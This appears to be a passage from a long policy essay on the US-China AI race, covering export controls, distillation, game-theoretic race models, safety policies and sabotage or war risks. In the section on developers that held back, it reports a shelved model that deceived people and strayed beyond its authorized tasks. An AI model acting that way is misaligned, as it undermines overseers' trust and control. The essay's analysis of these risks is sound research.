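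In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models by collecting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from them. The agencies said the companies had used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide who and where they were, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the six companies' strategy and a threat to American technological leadership.

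The accusation is plausible, but the advisory overstates at least some of it. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. Both came out more than six months after the original R1, so the claim can only be true of later versions. People who know the industry also disagree about how much distillation matters. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official calls it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

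The advisory recommended that American companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they found and make their models' answers subtly less useful to anyone they suspected of distillation. Although the advisory banned nothing, China's commerce ministry reacted within a day. The ministry called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*).

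The rule on renting chips followed in November. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) A data centre abroad now needs a licence for advanced American chips if it provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or with a parent company there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The rule also requires licences for sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Tencent and Alibaba warned the same week that the restrictions would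 slow their growth in AI, as Stan reported.

The link from Chinese workarounds to new American restrictions is well documented, because the officials who wrote the November rule gave the workaround as their reason. The evidence that the controls led to the workarounds is strong for renting chips, since most companies would rather own them. It is weaker for distillation, which saves money even for a company with all the chips it wants.

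Much of this chain could also stabilize. If the United States wants only to keep its chips away from Chinese developers, the controls form a balancing loop, in which each new rule closes a gap and new rules should become less frequent as the gaps run out. But the goal has grown. The controls at first covered chips and chipmaking tools, but they have since spread to rented computing, and in 2026 the Trump administration briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, as the American Action Forum, a think tank, points out. As long as Washington wants the largest possible lead, Chinese progress by any route will give it a reason for another restriction.

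### What would have happened without the controls

China would probably have tried to make its own chips anyway. Its chip fund began in 2014, and Beijing had already seen the danger of relying on American suppliers in 2018, when Washington temporarily banned sales to the telecoms company ZTE. But Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them. Without the US export controls, Huawei would have found it much harder to sell them its own, and Chinese chips would probably have improved more slowly.

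Without the chip controls, Chinese developers would also have had more compute, although money would still have limited them. China's AI build-out is 15 to 20 percent of the American level. If a yuan spent on Chinese chips buys half as much computing as a yuan spent on Nvidia's, the controls halve China's additions of compute to about 8–10 percent of the American level, but China would be far behind without them too. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium Group's report on Chinese AI financing, expects a shortage of money to matter more than the chip controls in the long run, according to Stan.

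If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, a developer with half as much compute as its rival reaches the same level four to five months later. That delay matters little if AI develops gradually, but it could matter a great deal to someone who thinks the first country to reach AGI will gain a lasting advantage.

Supporters of the controls can argue that the controls have slowed China more than provoked it. Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips use more power for the same work. Even Zhang, who thinks the controls gave China a stronger incentive to become independent, accepts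 that they raised Chinese companies' costs and limited their access to the best hardware. China still depends on foreign lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips.

Richardson's equations show what must be true for this argument to hold. In the earlier example, two identical rivals with reaction 0.3 and restraint 0.5 both settle at 5. Suppose the controls raise China's restraint to 0.7 by making its build-out more expensive. If China's reaction stays at 0.3, China settles at about 3.1 and the United States at about 3.8. If the controls also strengthen China's reaction, both levels fall by less, but the reaction would have to rise by two-thirds, to 0.5, to bring both sides back to 5. Controls can therefore make a rival react considerably more strongly and still slow the race overall.

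The evidence up to 2026 favours this defence. China has pushed hard for its own chips, but nothing suggests that any extra AI spending prompted by the controls has outweighed the compute China lost. The balance could change as Chinese chips improve, because the controls would deprive China of less compute while its distrust remained. Zhang describes this as a paradox in which each attempt at coercion makes the other side less dependent, so the next attempt has less effect. Asia Society quotes an April 2024 New York Fed study, which concluded that the controls also impose "significant costs" on the American companies whose technology they are supposed to protect.

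### When Washington relaxed its controls

American policy responds to more than fear of Chinese AI. In December 2025, almost a year after R1, Trump loosened the controls even though Chinese models had improved, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25 percent of the sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Trump said the decision would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. Fortune (2025) saw it as a sign of the influence that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had with the president.

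By mid-May 2026 the United States had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia had not shipped any, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). China was slow to buy because its government wanted companies to use domestic chips. The government also reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through American territory for Washington to collect its 25 percent, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

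James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences. Each company was thought to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. At about $30,000 each, that would be some 80,000 chips, fewer than one company's full allowance. Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) that Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips without saying why.

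The episode is evidence against a simple spiral, since the United States loosened a restriction while its rival was catching up. But it also suggests that reactions can outlast their cause. The controls had given Beijing a reason to support domestic chipmakers, and by the time Washington offered better chips, those companies needed protection from Nvidia. If China's reaction persists, relaxing a restriction will reduce the rivalry by less than imposing it increased it.

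The offer did not clearly test Chinese intentions, though, because the United States still banned its most advanced chips and took a cut of the sales. Beijing could reasonably regard it as a business deal instead of a step towards trust. CSIS observes that export controls were traditionally never up for negotiation. When they are, the other side has less reason to believe that a concession will last.

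### Domestic politics in both countries

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department made it easier to export H200 chips to China. That same month the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to restrict China's remote access to American technology, according to Scott Wise of the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described these developments as mixed signals. Richardson's equations assume that a country reacts to its rival in one steady way, but here the Commerce Department and the House reacted in opposite ways.

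The November rule also had domestic causes. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed and, according to Reuters, allegations of extramarital affairs. Senators were proposing stricter chip laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster notes that people expected Congress to examine the administration's record closely. The administration therefore had reason to look tough on China even if it had learned nothing new about Chinese AI. However, many members of Congress wanted tighter controls because they feared China, so the domestic pressure was partly a result of the rivalry.

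Manus, a company that had moved from China to Singapore, makes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as market research or writing an app. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus, and on 27 April 2026 China ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal in a single sentence that gave no reason, according to Chan, Leung and Chan (2026), in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. This was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under rules that date from 2021, according to Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*.

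An analyst quoted by Chan and colleagues said the ban mirrored American export controls. Zhang instead reads it as a warning to Chinese founders that they can no longer combine Chinese talent with American capital by moving to Singapore. Both readings are plausible, and because the order included no explanation, the records test cannot determine which is right. Timing is not a reliable guide either. Three days after the ban, the US Federal Communications Commission tightened restrictions on testing laboratories in China. This could look like retaliation, but three days is very little time for a regulator to draft new rules.

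### Talks in September and November 2026

The two governments kept talking while they added restrictions. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Earlier that month, Bessent had said of the AI race, "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to Chen and Li. A government that wants to win the race can still want an incident channel, to help it learn whether a cyberattack came from a rival's army or from an AI system that its developer had lost control of.

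In November the Trump administration issued the rule on renting chips on the same day that Trump left for Asia, but he and Xi still discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

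The talks are evidence that a hostile step does not always lead to a worse one. They are weaker evidence that the rivalry is easing, because talking requires little of either side and neither has made a concession the other could verify. The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but nothing announced in September or November limits how many chips either country buys, how many data centres it builds or how capable its models become.

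## Whether competition makes developers and governments less cautious

Fear of rivals has made some AI developers and governments less cautious. The clearest evidence is in companies' safety policies, some of which now let the company weaken its safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without them. The effect on American law is harder to measure, because people who warn about China often have other reasons to oppose regulation. Even so, developers have held back powerful models while competing with rivals.

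### A model in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a less capable team can compensate by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

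A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures hostility. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

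s = μ/(en),

so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams take every precaution.

The paper has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
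| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In a model of an AI race, less hostility between teams always reduces the danger, and the danger is always lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capability. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its own safety until the runner-up would gain nothing by undercutting it. Its safety level then equals its lead divided by the level of hostility, so a leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions.

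Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. In that case, having more teams makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach these levels step by step, with each team cutting safety in response to the others' cuts. Suppose two teams know nothing about capabilities, with μ = 1 and e = 1. If one starts with complete safety, the other does best with a safety level of 0.82. The first then does best with 0.70, and the other with 0.62. This reinforcing loop has a gain below 1, so the cuts shrink and both teams approach 0.5, or half of complete safety.

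The result depends heavily on how much worse a disaster is than losing. Suppose a team values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −10. Its hostility on the model's scale is then only 1/11, and with μ = 1, up to 11 such teams would take every precaution if they knew nothing about capabilities. Teams are therefore most likely to cut corners if they dread a rival's victory or do not believe in the danger. In the model, every precaution slows a team down, but in practice some safety work pays for itself because customers want AI that follows instructions.

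### Races in which one side is behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft on international races for risky technologies, added the option of waiting. In the model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by luck. In each period a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides.

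As in the earlier model, reducing hostility never increases the danger. But a close race can be safer than an uneven one. A state far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can achieve the same performance with a version it understands better. A hostile state only somewhat behind may gamble on technology it barely understands, because that is its best chance of winning. If this is right, chip controls that keep China slightly behind could be more dangerous than controls that leave it far behind. Stafford and colleagues caution against trying to manage the gap on this basis, and think reducing hostility may work better.

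In the same model, safety research can also backfire. In an example with fairly low hostility, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above 17 percent the laggard may wait, and above 20 percent the leader may too. Research that lowered the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. When hostility is high, states are more likely to be deploying their riskiest technology already, so making it safer is more likely to help.

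Governments have taken such risks before. In 1942 physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and some concern lasted until the first test in July 1945. Stafford and colleagues attribute the decision to go ahead partly to fear of a German bomb. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so that fear better explains why the project began than why the test took place. Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded is a clearer case. He knew it raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command", but he wanted to be sure of stopping an invasion.

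### Giving up regulation for speed

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the story of an AI race leads governments to drop safety rules without gaining security. In his view, dropping the rules makes sense only if they slow developers enough to matter, the resulting lead lasts, and being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

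His strongest evidence is about how long leads last. On a public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though private investment in AI in 2024 was about 12 times as high in the United States as in China. A country that drops its safeguards to get ahead may therefore soon face rivals with the same dangerous capabilities, while having weaker protection against cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that escapes human control.

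Abiri sees a narrower version of the same trade-off in China. The country's 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Beijing's internal debates are closed to outsiders, so it is hard to tell how much fear of the United States influenced the change.

The main reply is that even a few months' lead can matter. A country that gets the best hacking model first can fix its own software before an enemy finds the same flaws. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that a pause would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". Abiri himself accepts that the trade might be rational if a year's lead brought decisive benefits, such as secure infrastructure or a breakthrough in defence.

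How much a rule weakens a country's security depends on how long it delays the country's developers. If the country had a seven-month lead, a 90-day wait before each release would use up about 40 percent of it, and a 30-day wait about 14 percent. But a developer can keep training its next model during the wait, and a government could do much of its own testing during the two to three months developers already spend testing and preparing a model for release. Short reviews therefore probably reduce security only a little, while a long ban on training could reduce it a lot if rivals ignored the ban.

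### The race argument in American politics

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that AI's importance to American competitiveness and national security called for federal rules instead of state ones. Two of OpenAI's competitors were more favourable. Anthropic said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it.

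Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, objecting that the bill singled out the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. Opponents of the bill had also argued that it would hurt the United States in its competition with China, but Newsom's veto message did not rely on that argument, and nothing in the public record shows that it decided the outcome. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

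The race argument has also failed outright. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

In May 2026, Trump called off an executive order on AI and cybersecurity hours before the signing ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). The order would have set up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release.

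The president's public explanation passes the records test, but other accounts suggest different reasons. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reported that several chief executives also could not attend the ceremony.

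David Sacks, who had recently left his post as the White House's AI adviser, reportedly called Trump that morning and warned that the order would hurt the United States in its race with China and that the voluntary reviews might later become compulsory, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Press reports said that Musk and Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order, but Musk denied it and said that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic had both favoured the voluntary system, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). American developers facing the same Chinese competitors therefore disagreed about whether the order was a danger.

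Trump signed a revised order 12 days later. It gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, whereas the May draft allowed up to 90. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under the final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes compulsory licensing. Sacks had pushed for that wording and for the shorter period, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

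The final order kept most of the draft. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the two texts as nearly identical. The race argument may have helped to cut the government's early access by two-thirds, but the administration still ended up with more oversight than before. The advance in capability had created the demand for that oversight. After Anthropic announced Mythos, Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve called in the chief executives of Wall Street banks to warn them about the model's hacking abilities.

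Fear of foreign rivals can also lead the US government to tighten controls on American developers. For example, the administration briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models.

Trump took a firmer line in September, after Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. He accepted that some guardrails might be needed but said that winning the race would itself help deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He and his allies dismissed the executives' warnings as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). This is the best example of rivalry between states preventing a limit on companies, because several leading developers had asked for one. Trump might have refused anyway, because he dislikes regulation.

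### Safety policies that mention competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model with dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying that it might adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

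The reasoning is that a second dangerous model adds little harm once the first is available. This reasoning, like the similar assumption in Abraham and colleagues' model, is weaker if each new model adds its own chance of disaster. The clause could also lead companies to weaken safeguards step by step, since one company's lapse gives the next a reason to relax. The clause permits OpenAI to weaken a safeguard, but that is not evidence that it has done so.

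Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, had committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, regardless of what other developers did. The new version dropped that commitment. Kaplan told *TIME* magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while its competitors rushed ahead. The company would now consider a delay if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader is only as cautious as its lead allows.

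Anthropic, a developer known for its emphasis on safety, withdrew a specific promise and named its competitors as a reason. That is stronger evidence of competition's effect than a general warning about China. However, Anthropic also cited the difficulty of telling whether a model has become dangerous and the lack of government action, and competition is a convenient excuse for a company that wants to keep growing.

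Companies can become careless even without fear of rivals. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI keeps getting cheaper to use while checking its work still takes scarce human time. Suppose that checking a system costs a company $4 million, and that an unchecked system has a 5 percent chance of causing $200 million of damage, of which the company would pay $20 million. Skipping the check saves the company $4 million and adds $1 million to its expected costs, so the company skips it, even though the total expected damage is $10 million. A monopoly would do the same, but competition strengthens the incentive if customers choose the cheaper product and cannot tell that it is unchecked.

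### Developers that held back

Anthropic limited the release of Mythos in April 2026 because it feared that hackers could use the model against critical infrastructure. The decision shows that a developer can put safety ahead of immediate revenue, although Anthropic had already gained some of the competitive benefit by showing investors and customers what it could build.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing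 its releases.

This is good evidence against a simple race to the bottom, in which competition would stop any company from withholding a finished model. But the commercial cost was probably modest. Businesses do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have held this one back just to protect its reputation. OpenAI also kept developing new models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted and competitors could match, but that posed a serious danger to people who were not customers.

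When competitors all keep the same safety commitments, caution puts each of them at less of a disadvantage. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments come from a voluntary accord that Trump announced while rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Fear of China therefore did not stop him from backing some common safeguards at home, though these do not require any company to slow down. How strict they will be is still undecided, because the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

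## How a race could lead to sabotage or war

Competition over AI could lead to sabotage or war if one side believed it was about to fall permanently behind but could still stop its rival. A deliberate war to stop an AI project is unlikely, mainly because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is easier to imagine, and so is a crisis that starts over something else, such as Taiwan, and becomes harder to control because of AI.

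### Whether arms races precede wars

Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre applied to AI, also studied how often such races end in war. In 1979 he examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. An arms race came before 28 of them, and 23 of those led to war, compared with only three of the other 71.

Much of this difference arose because Wallace counted each world war as many separate wars, one for each pair of countries that fought. In 1983 Paul Diehl repeated the count with fewer duplicates and a different measure of military build-up. In his data, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up on both sides led to war, and 10 of the 13 wars began without such a build-up.

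Later work gives more support to a link between arms races and war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) as evidence that arms races can cause conflict. Gibler and his colleagues first listed arms races between long-standing rivals, then checked what followed. They found that both military disputes and wars became more likely. Susan Sample found that military build-ups made disputes more likely to end in war before 1945 but not afterwards, perhaps because of nuclear weapons.

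Even a strong link would not prove that arming causes war, because countries that expect to fight arm themselves first. These studies also measured armed forces and military budgets, so their results may not apply to a race in which companies build commercial data centres.

### Why a rising country cannot promise restraint

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational governments sometimes fail to reach one partly because they keep secrets from each other. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct Russia's estimate without revealing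 how it planned to win.

Fearon's other explanation, the commitment problem, applies even when both sides know everything about each other. Suppose two countries divide 100 units a year. Today each has an even chance of winning a war. The winner would take all 100 units a year from then on, but the war would do each side damage equivalent to losing 10 units a year. Fighting now is worth 40 units a year to each country on average. Next year the rising country's chance of winning will increase to 60 percent, so fighting will be worth only 30 a year to the declining one. From then on, the rising country has no reason to offer it more than 30.

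The most the rising country can do to prevent an attack is to hand over all 100 units this year. If δ is the value of a unit next year compared with a unit today, the declining country's choices are worth:

Fight now: 40/(1 − δ)

Wait: at most 100 + 30δ/(1 − δ)

Fighting is better than waiting if δ is above 6/7 (about 0.86). For example, a government with a δ of 0.95 would expect 800 from fighting and no more than 670 from waiting.

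Both countries would do better with a permanent split of 50 each than by fighting. But the rising country could demand 70 next year, and nobody could hold it to its earlier promise. Fearon points out that the declining country fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

The size and speed of the shift both matter. If the rising country were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage that would leave its rival with nothing, the rival's government would fight even with a δ of just over 0.6. With a δ of 0.95, a fall from 40 to 30 leads to war if it happens in one year, but not if it happens in equal steps over four years, because the rising country then has time to make up for each step with new concessions.

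A rising country can also avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this when they gained territory, by letting their rivals make gains too. Sharing advanced models or chips might serve the same purpose, though American export controls restrict such sharing.

The theory is better at explaining why a war could happen than at predicting whether one will. For instance, Fearon thinks German leaders' fear that Russia was growing too strong made them more willing to risk war in 1914, but did not cause the war on its own.

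### Would anyone attack an AI project?

A preventive attack is one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Katzke and Futerman warn that a race to superintelligence could start a war unless the rivals do not understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rivals think they can still win. A frightened rival might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles and hope that its victim would not start a nuclear war over data centres.

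The argument applies only if superintelligence would bring a sudden leap in military power and could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. If other countries could keep up or still retaliate, they would have much less reason to attack, but there would also be much less reason to race. The exception for rivals who think they can win suggests that a close race is less likely to provoke an attack than the large lead American officials have sought.

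RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that a country was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This fits the commitment problem, because a country with a monopoly will lose ground as soon as a rival catches up. The country with the monopoly would also be attacking from a position of strength, while a laggard would have to attack a stronger opponent over a breakthrough that might never come. If that is right, the leader, currently the United States, is the more likely attacker.

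The history of nuclear weapons also suggests that such attacks would be rare between great powers. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. An attack on China's AI industry today would be far more dangerous, because China could respond with nuclear missiles.

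China may have little interest in attacking. Karl Mueller suggests in the collection from Perry World House and RAND that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first and then put it to better use. In that case they would want to steal American research, and sabotaging it would be counterproductive. China's record of catching up within months makes this a reasonable strategy, unless its leaders come to believe that the next American lead will be permanent.

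Beliefs about AGI could therefore matter as much as the technology. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought the first country to have AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though this meant bypassing normal procedures. This is only modest evidence about real leaders, because participants in an exercise do not bear the consequences of their advice. But it points to a dilemma, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare or make them more willing to attack. The newsletter Import AI also raises this dilemma in discussing the RAND research on preventive attack.

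A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, also starts from Fearon's theory but argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The disagreement is hard to settle because the theory does not specify how large or sudden the shift in power would be.

### When sabotage looks cheaper than building

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) uses a diagram of causes and effects to show how competition in AI between two countries might turn destructive. Each country needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Growth makes these scarce, scarcity prompts investment, and investment allows more growth after a delay. When a rival's AI becomes more powerful, a country feels threatened and tries to obtain more of all five. In the final version of the diagram, it can also try to deprive its rival of them.

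A simple example shows why a country might switch from adding compute to sabotaging its rival's. Suppose it has 60 units of compute and its rival has 100. It can raise the ratio from 0.6 to 0.8 by adding 20 units or by destroying 25 of its rival's. Adding units becomes more expensive as chips and power run short, while the cost of sabotage may stay the same. A country that wants AI only for its own economy gains nothing from destroying a rival's chips, so the switch makes sense only for a country that cares about relative power.

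Successful sabotage reduces the threat from a rival, which creates a balancing loop for the side that uses it. If the rival rebuilds and retaliates, the attacks form a reinforcing loop.

Clancy and Naugle's main example comes from the Gulf. They write that on 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The damage caused outages across the region. Data Center Dynamics, the trade publication they cite, reported that Amazon confirmed drones had hit the two Emirati sites. Iran later named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets and threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates, but did not carry out the threat.

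The strikes are good evidence that cheap drones can disable expensive data centres. But they only weakly support the claim that competition over AI leads to attacks, because the United States had attacked Iran the month before, and Iran is not a leading AI developer. A country at war with the United States has reason to hit valuable American property within its reach, whether or not it contains AI chips.

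### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

Some strategists think the vulnerability of AI projects could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Schmidt and Wang had both earlier urged Washington to spend more on AI to compete with China.

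Under MAIM, a country that races to build superintelligence threatens its rivals because it may dominate them if it keeps control of the system, or endanger everyone if it doesn't. Rivals will therefore try to disable the project, starting with covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. If every country expects this response, none has much reason to start such a project.

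The threat of sabotage can deter racing even if the sabotage might fail. In the earlier example of a race, a side that races alone gets 10, while mutual restraint gives each side 6. If there is no risk of an accident and successful sabotage would leave the racer with nothing, the threat deters racing when sabotage has more than a 40 percent chance of succeeding.

Critics doubt that it would have even that chance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Governments would also struggle to decide when to act under MAIM, because they would be responding to a rival's research progress rather than, as under mutual assured destruction, to an attack that everyone can see. They may know about that progress only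 from unreliable intelligence, and there is no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable.

Past sabotage has more often delayed its targets than made them give up. The malware Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enrichment. Secret sabotage is an especially weak warning, because engineers may mistake it for an ordinary fault and learn nothing about what their rival will tolerate. A delay of a few months could still matter if a rival needed only that long to catch up.

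The balance might not last, either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then depend on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. A country that saw its rival's defences improving might also decide to attack while it still could, which is another form of the commitment problem.

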